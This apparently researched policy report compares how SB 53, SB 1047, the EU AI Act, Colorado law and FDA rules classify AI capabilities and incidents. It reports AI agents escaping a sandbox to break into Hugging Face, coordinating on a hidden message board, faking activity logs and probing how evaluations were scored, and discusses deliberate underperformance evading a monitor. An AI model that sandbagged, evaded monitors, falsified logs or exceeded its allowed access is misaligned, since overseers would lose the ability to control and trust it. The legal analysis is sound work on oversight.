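**Lowering the barrier for non-experts.** An uplift trial fits this phrase well, since it compares novices who have AI with novices who do not. The comparison with internet search also suits SB 53, which excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. But a regulator would have to choose the size of the effect. In the trial with 153 novices, 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core workflow. Suppose a regulator decided that doubling this rate, to 13.2 percent, would count as substantially lowering the barrier. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

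n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The constants allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. The result is about 320 people per group, so the trial would need roughly four times as many participants. It would also take eight weeks of laboratory work, during which the developer might release a stronger model.

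A question set is much quicker to run but tests a different claim. GPT-6 Astra's score on virology troubleshooting, about two and a half times the expert average, is good evidence of the "expert-level assistance" in SB 53. It is weaker evidence that a beginner could use the advice, as the executive order's wording required. OpenAI already treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help, so under a law with the order's wording, that classification would probably be the main evidence against the company.

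OpenAI's sandbagging experiment comes close to testing a model's ability to evade human oversight. A monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The catch rate depends on both the model and the monitor, so a developer could raise it by building a better monitor without changing the model.

Nor is it obvious which rate would be low enough to count as evasion. If a monitor catches each harmful act with a probability of 11 percent, independently of the others, the chance that it misses 20 in a row is

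0.89^20 ≈ 0.10.

If a monitor missed each act 89 percent of the time and its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of 20 acts about 90 percent of the time, which might be enough for an operator to stop the model. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has found one way past a monitor can use it again. If a single act could do the damage, the monitor would have only an 11 percent chance of catching it.

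The phrase could also refer to either what a model can do or what it tends to do. OpenAI's experiment is evidence only of what a model can do. That would have been relevant under the executive order, where the test was how well a model performed at risky tasks. SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk of an incident in which the model evades control, so evidence of how it behaves without the experiment's instructions matters more.

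The phrase about matching the most advanced models has the most fully developed test. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines four benchmarks into one score. It applies principal component analysis to the results of more than 30 models to find the weighted mix of scores along which the models differ most. To score a model, a regulator would write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by its weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

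| Benchmark | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 2.60 |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. The study used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example and left the choice of reference model to the regulator.

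That choice matters more than the mathematics. Between GPT-4o and o1, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 29 percentage points and the MATH score by 45. These gains alone add

3.27 × 0.29 + 2.30 × 0.45 ≈ 1.98

to the score, so o1 would reach about 2.97 even with no improvement on the other benchmarks. OpenAI released both models in 2024. If the regulator chose o1 as the reference, GPT-4o would fall far below the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues advise placing the threshold between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it. The regulator must therefore decide who belongs to the group before the formula can help to classify anyone else.

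The formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, for perfect results on all four benchmarks, and it can no longer separate models once several approach that figure. The study warned that HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025. It recommends dropping a benchmark when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months.

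To save money, the study would stop testing any model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. This makes deliberate underperformance easier. A model with 64 percent on that benchmark and perfect results on the other three would score about 3.96 on the full formula, far above GPT-4o, but it would not be given the later tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the risk to a developer's reputation to discourage deliberate underperformance. They also want the regulator's results to prevail if the regulator gets much better results with the provider's stated method.

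Even an accurate score for general ability would not fully measure how dangerous a model is. Under Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The four benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning and programming, but none tests for weapons development or deception. Hobbhahn and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

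### Abilities that the statutes leave out

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific than the Act. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American texts categorise these risks differently.

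| Ability | Executive Order 14110 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people to make weapons of mass destruction | Named, for non-experts | Named | Named, if the help is expert-level |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Escaping human control | Named, if through deception | Named | Named |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | Not named | Named | Not named |
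| Automating AI research | Not named | Named as a source of risk | Not named |

The order's examples were illustrations, so an agency could have added to them. SB 53 has a closed list, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, which excludes a great deal. OpenAI's experts directed Astra when it broke out of a hardened browser. If criminals directed a model in the same way and shut down a hospital network, the attack might fall outside the definition, however much the model contributed.

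The gap between the statutes and current measurement is largest for automated AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds for it, and METR tests for it. Neither SB 53's definition nor the articles of the AI Act mention it, although a recital to the Act refers to models "training other models". A model that doubled the pace of AI progress would not itself injure 50 people in a single incident by doing so. It could make such an incident more likely by helping to produce more dangerous models, but SB 53 requires the incident to involve a frontier model doing one of the three things it lists.

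The Code does better because it treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk and includes the autonomous creation of AI systems under loss of control. It calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, normally based on capabilities. Each signatory still proposes its own tiers, so two companies could test for the same ability but set different thresholds.

### The case for open wording

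The best argument for open wording is that it outlasts individual tests, and the record of saturated benchmarks supports this. A law that named a benchmark in 2024 could easily have chosen HumanEval, and the law might have been useless before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. "Capabilities that match or exceed" those of the best models will still have a meaning when evaluators have replaced every current test.

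Open wording can also cover events that legislators did not foresee in detail. In its 2024 explanation of the Act, the European Commission listed "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" among the systemic risks. In October 2026, after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The AI Office then asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and the scientific panel contributed to the questions. The Office did not need an amendment to do this. This is good evidence that a regulator can use broad wording to ask about a new danger, but not that it can use such wording to decide which models to classify.

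The EU is better placed than California to interpret these descriptions consistently. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, so one body can develop a consistent reading. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's new powers, which include obtaining access to models for evaluation and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In California, each large developer writes its own thresholds. The state can penalise false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 protects statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. That protection would usually cover a mistaken but defensible reading of a test.

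This flexibility leaves developers uncertain. A company planning to train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations knows that it will fall below the EU's compute threshold, but not whether the finished model will match the most advanced ones. That depends on the company's own results, on what competitors release in the meantime and on how the Commission compares the models. A published decision on even one borderline model would give such a company more guidance than the definition does.

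## Incident definitions and the Hugging Face break-in

Some duties in AI law begin only when something goes wrong. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

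OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. For the test, it switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

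### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its September 2025 analysis of the bill.

| Kind of incident | Result required | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
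| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm, presumably on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophic risk | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

The reporting duty applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving other foundation models. The model need not be on sale, because the reporting form asks whether the incident involved internal use. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model still in training. If a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes after 9 × 10^25, the developer is already a frontier developer, but the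 model is arguably not yet a frontier model.

The break-in fits the third kind of incident well, since OpenAI's models left the environment the company meant to keep them in. The fourth kind is narrower because it requires deception aimed at the developer, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The law's text does not clearly exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it expressly does. The phrase "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and it did not instruct the models to leave the sandbox. OpenAI could reply that evasion is a normal part of hacking, so a hacking test is also designed to elicit evasion. That reading would exempt much unplanned behaviour, since developers often discover it while testing for something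 else.

According to the committee, legislators addressed opponents' concerns partly by limiting "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee does not name the categories, but they were probably the first and third, which both require death or bodily injury. Without the words "causing death or bodily injury", the third category would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in if its models passed the compute threshold.

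The harm requirement has a practical advantage, since it is usually easier to agree on whether somebody was injured than on whether a risk has increased. But it conflicts with the purpose of the law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that policymakers can write better rules later. The report adds that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If the state receives reports only of incidents with casualties, it will learn little from the near misses that come before them.

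### Why the state treated it as outside the law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Pho (2026) attributes this to the short list of reportable incidents in an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An office spokesperson added that SB 53 was meant to cover only some cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Both explanations concern the type of incident, and neither mentions training compute.

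Sam McCandlish of Anthropic instead says that the compute threshold, taken alone, left the break-in outside regulation. Both explanations could be true, because a report is due only if the model, the conduct and the result all qualify, but they would call for different amendments.

If the legislature removed only the 10^26 threshold, the first three kinds of incident would still not cover the break-in without an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth would cover it only if officials accepted that it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the legislature instead kept the threshold and removed the injury requirement for loss of control, the break-in would be reportable if at least one of the models involved had used more than 10^26 operations. KQED and Mission Local give no compute totals for the models, so McCandlish could be right that they fell below the threshold. The state's statements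 still support the harm requirement as the main reason the break-in was not reportable. California's November recommendations for standards covering all AI companies would address McCandlish's objection, but covering more companies would not by itself make more kinds of incident reportable.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The developer decides first whether an incident qualifies, so when the state receives no report, it cannot easily tell whether nothing happened or the developer read the definition narrowly. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they are unlikely to know about one inside a developer's test environment.

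### What METR recorded

At OpenAI's invitation, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined records of the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents left messages for one another on a hidden message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local describes the aim as stealing the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

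SB 53's definition does not include most of these findings. An attack by 700 coordinated agents counts no more than an attack by one, and access to another company's confidential data counts only if it leads to a listed kind of harm. Coordination matters to technical investigators because it shows what the agents could do together and how hard they might be to stop, but under the statute it could matter only as evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

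Of the findings, the faked logs fit the law best, because falsifying a record can be a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. They make the fourth kind of incident, which requires no actual harm, a serious possibility. The remaining question is whether the agents' actions showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

There is a reasonable case that the models showed an increase in catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents did both over about two and a half days. But the target was a platform for AI models, and as far as public accounts show, the break-in did not come close to killing anyone. The statute also does not specify a baseline for the increase. An official could compare the models with their predecessors, with what OpenAI had believed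 about them, or with ordinary criminal hackers, and each comparison could lead to a different answer.

METR's inquiry was also narrow. It covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards were, or how well OpenAI investigated and corrected the problem. Their findings are therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI had been careless.

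### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gives his claim considerable support.

SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The break-in plausibly fits both, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and the sandbox had failed to contain them. The definition did not require deception or an actual injury, and it had no exception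 for evaluations.

But SB 1047 still required an increase in the risk of critical harm, which it defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from certain criminal conduct by a model with little human oversight, or comparably grave harm. This wording may have been stricter than SB 53's, because the incident itself had to increase the risk, while under SB 53 it is enough that the model's conduct "demonstrates" an increased risk. If OpenAI's models were already able and inclined to break out, the attack may only have revealed a danger that had existed for weeks, and a state official could have argued this under SB 1047 to avoid requiring a report.

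For a newly trained model, SB 1047's test was also no broader than SB 53's. It required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The bill covered copies of such a model combined with other software, so running the model as an agent would not have taken it outside the law. But if McCandlish's explanation is correct and the models fell below 10^26 operations, SB 1047 probably would not have covered them either. The bill would have let a state agency change the 10^26 threshold, but the first revision was not due until January 2027.

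Wiener's claim is therefore plausible but not certain. The bill, had it applied, would have required OpenAI to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. It would also have required developers to have annual independent audits from January 2026. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have started work on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent such losses of control. An audit might have found weaknesses in the sandbox before July, but only if the auditor had looked closely at how OpenAI tested unfinished models.

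### OpenAI's request for an amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined a potential serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

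This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken customer or partner data. Because the definition says "could", a regulator would not have to settle that question or estimate the probability of a disaster.

| | SB 53 | SB 1047, vetoed | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same figure, plus more than $100 million in compute | Frontier models, including those in training or evaluation |
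| Conduct | Four listed kinds of incident | Includes autonomous behaviour that no user requested and critical failures of controls | Conduct that could defeat another party's security and expose its confidential information |
| Result | Injury, catastrophic harm or, for deception, increased catastrophic risk | Demonstrably increased risk of critical harm | Possible exposure of the information |
| Hugging Face break-in | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably covered, if the models qualified | Covered, if the models qualified |

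OpenAI's wording is much less useful for incidents without an outside victim. Shortly before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI reported that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. If the model only posted there, it may not have bypassed GitHub's security. California has also alleged that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. A definition limited to third parties would exclude that incident, even though a model that can take over its developer's systems may be more dangerous than one that breaks into a single outside company.

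In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, who made a different criticism. Kimura argued that the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection would be stronger if the rules applied to every developer, but they apply only above the compute threshold, so the companies that must pay for monitoring can already afford very large training runs.

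### California's lawsuit

California did not need SB 53 to sue OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much broader laws in its caption. These are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the section of the Civil Code on public nuisances.

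Neither law has a compute threshold or requires a catastrophe. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the nuisance claim is that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Capability evaluations could be evidence of what OpenAI knew. A high score on a hacking test before July would help the state show that the company should have expected an escape to be dangerous, regardless of how much compute was used to train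 the model.

OpenAI disputes the state's approach. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. That other laboratories have the same problem does not show that OpenAI took reasonable precautions, but it may make the break-in look less like the product of one company's culture, which is how the complaint describes it.

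It takes a long time to learn about incidents through a lawsuit. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI eventually admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If none of those incidents injured anyone, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them as a loss of control.

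Mandatory reports would have given the state earlier warning, although each report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public might still have learned little, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027. A court order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, which have disclosed that their own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

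## Categories based on intended use

A program that sorts job applications can keep a qualified person out of work, even though it may take very little compute to train and be useless for building weapons. The EU AI Act covers such a program because of its intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or an AI component that keeps such a product safe. It also classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses include filtering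 applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring workers' performance.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation are the evidence of a system's intended purpose. The provider must classify the system before selling it, so a system can be high-risk before anybody has used it. Human review of the output does not change the purpose, so it does not by itself make the system low-risk.

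Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it is intended to do any one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's health, reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database.

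The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, but adds no separate assessment of how much risk a system poses. A system that meets one of them is exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". Error rates therefore do not affect the classification. A tool for ranking applicants is high-risk even if it is excellent, while a scheduling tool is exempt even if it often gives applicants the wrong interview time.

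### One assistant, two jobs

Suppose a provider sells an AI office assistant for writing correspondence, and a retailer uses it to write letters to customers. Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list that use. Then a recruiter at the retailer gives the assistant 200 CVs and asks for the ten best applicants. The model and its test scores are unchanged, but ranking applicants is a listed use. None of the exemptions applies, because the ranking affects who gets an interview and the assistant evaluates people from their personal data.

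The Commission's draft examples show how small the difference between two legal categories can be, even within recruitment.

| What the system does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement | Exempt |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter chose | Exempt |
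| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside the listed use |

Whether the retailer or the provider is responsible depends on how the provider described the assistant. If the provider clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials, the retailer may have changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so it is unclear whether a single request from a recruiter would count as such a change.

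If the provider presented the assistant as suitable for almost anything, however, the draft guidelines would treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses. The assistant would then have been high-risk before the recruiter used it, even for customers who only wrote letters with it. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider that advertised the assistant for that use. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose products advertise them for recruitment and other human resources work, and may find it hard to avoid the high-risk classification.

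Providers have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly. Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), normally requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The retailer would then have to show that the assistant ranks applicants accurately, without any right under that provision to the information it needed. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers to a high-risk system to agree in writing on information and access, which might give the retailer some of what it needed.

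### What a general score leaves out

The tests in a laboratory's system card mostly concern general ability and dangerous misuse. A high score in virology or hacking does not show a retailer whether the assistant treats job applicants fairly, and even a test of how well it ranks them could miss unfair treatment. Suppose a tool sorts 100 men and 100 women into suitable and unsuitable applicants and makes 20 mistakes. Its accuracy is 90 percent whether it wrongly rejects 10 men and 10 women or 20 women and no men. An evaluator has to count the errors for each group separately to see the difference.

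In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial and open models on hiring, using CVs that differed in the apparent race and sex of the applicant. Simple prompts against bias had worked in earlier, artificial tests, but when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The size and direction of the bias may have changed since 2025, but the experiment shows that a model that scores as fair in one setting can be biased in another.

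Human review may not correct such a bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations were strongly biased, participants followed the bias up to about 90 percent of the time. This supports the Commission's view that a human reviewer should not be enough to exempt a system from the high-risk category.

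Writing CVs and ranking them are harder to separate than the legal categories suggest. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to favour CVs they wrote themselves. In the paper's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Under the draft guidelines, the ranking tool is high-risk and the CV-writing tool falls outside the listed use, but the unfairness arises when both tools use the same model.

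### When an agent chooses the task

Classifying systems by intended purpose works best when a person decides in advance what a system will do, but an AI agent can choose its own intermediate steps. If a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy, it might search for candidates, score them and contact only the top five, even though neither the manager nor the provider specified scoring.

The draft guidelines deal with agents mainly to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. They treat linked agents as one system if the agents' combined actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose". This would cover a recruitment product made of several agents, but it may not cover a general office agent that starts ranking people on its own.

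The Commission's presumption about broadly marketed products could fill much of that gap. It applies particularly where a high-risk use is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". But this makes the legal category depend partly on what a system can do. In 2026, a provider might describe an agent as suitable for "all office work" even though it could not yet run a recruitment campaign. If a 2027 update made it good enough to run one, its intended purpose could expand without any change in the description. This is also drift, but in this case more systems come under the law as models improve.

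The Omnibus combines purpose and capability more explicitly in its ban on AI "nudification", which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if its design or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. An evaluator can test reproducibility by trying to make the system produce a banned image, without asking what the provider intended.

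### Why the EU postponed the duties

A provider can classify its system by reading Annex III, but the requirements it must then meet are much harder to check. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Technical standards are supposed to turn such words into procedures. If the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

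The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. According to DLA Piper, they were due on 2 February 2026, and the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May.

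The Omnibus, formally Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union gives late standards as one reason for moving the date to December 2027, along with missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Under the old date, providers would have had to guess which tests a regulator would accept. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, but it covers how a provider manages quality as an organisation. The others were still in development, so some requirements could lack agreed tests in December 2027.

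The delay also has a longer-lasting effect, because the duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. If a provider first sells a ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to bring such tools to market. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant design change, although the replacement could alter the tool's accuracy and bias more than any other update.

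### Colorado's two statutes

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. In April 2026, xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side (Holland & Knight, 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

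| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated decision-making technology that processes personal data |
| Link to the decision | Makes it or is a "substantial factor" in it | Used to "materially influence" it |
| Main duties | Preventing discrimination by algorithms | Notices, records, correction of data and human review |
| Start | Planned for 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it |

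The new law changed companies' duties more than it changed which systems are covered. Both laws apply to "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, although the new one leaves out legal services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines material influence as output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If an employer uses such a tool and rejects an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

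Colorado's main definition depends on how somebody uses the technology, whereas the EU's depends on what the provider intended. If an AI office agent ranked job applicants without being asked and the employer relied on its list, the agent would have materially influenced the decision, regardless of what its maker intended.

The new law is more lenient toward makers of general assistants than the Commission's draft is. It excludes tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative processing. It also excludes chatbots that give information or generate content, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. If the retailer from the earlier example deliberately used the assistant to rank applicants, it would probably lose this second exclusion, because it would then intend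 the assistant for a consequential decision. The retailer would have to notify the applicants, but the assistant's maker would owe the retailer no documentation unless the maker had marketed, configured or licensed the assistant for that kind of decision.

### Health chatbots as medical devices

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "objective intent", which it can infer from a company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

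The FDA revised two guidance documents in January 2026. *General Wellness* covers low-risk products that encourage healthy living without claiming to treat a disease. *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains when software that advises health professionals is not a device, which requires that the professional be able to review the basis of the advice independently. In revising the second document, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

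The statutory exclusion for advice to professionals does not cover advice to patients. A chatbot intended to tell patients that a rash is probably shingles may therefore be regulated as a device, even though one that tells doctors the same thing may not be. The maker of a patient chatbot can try to avoid regulation by disclaiming diagnosis. OpenAI, for example, states that ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company also tests its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it built with 262 doctors. A good score is evidence that a model can give medical advice, but the model's legal category depends on whether the company intends people to use it for diagnosis.

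There is a reasonable argument for treating patients and doctors differently. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that gave medical scenarios to nearly 1,300 members of the public. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that used other sources. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the models' suggestions. A regulator who had seen only the 94.9 percent figure would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped patients. The models were from 2024, however, and newer ones may ask better questions.

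### Levels of driving automation

Driving automation is a clear example of classification by intended use. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 4, it drives itself under set conditions and does not rely on a person to take over. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature to be used, so good driving performance doesn't raise a Level 2 feature to a higher level. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3, so they don't cover supervised systems, even those that rarely need a driver's help.

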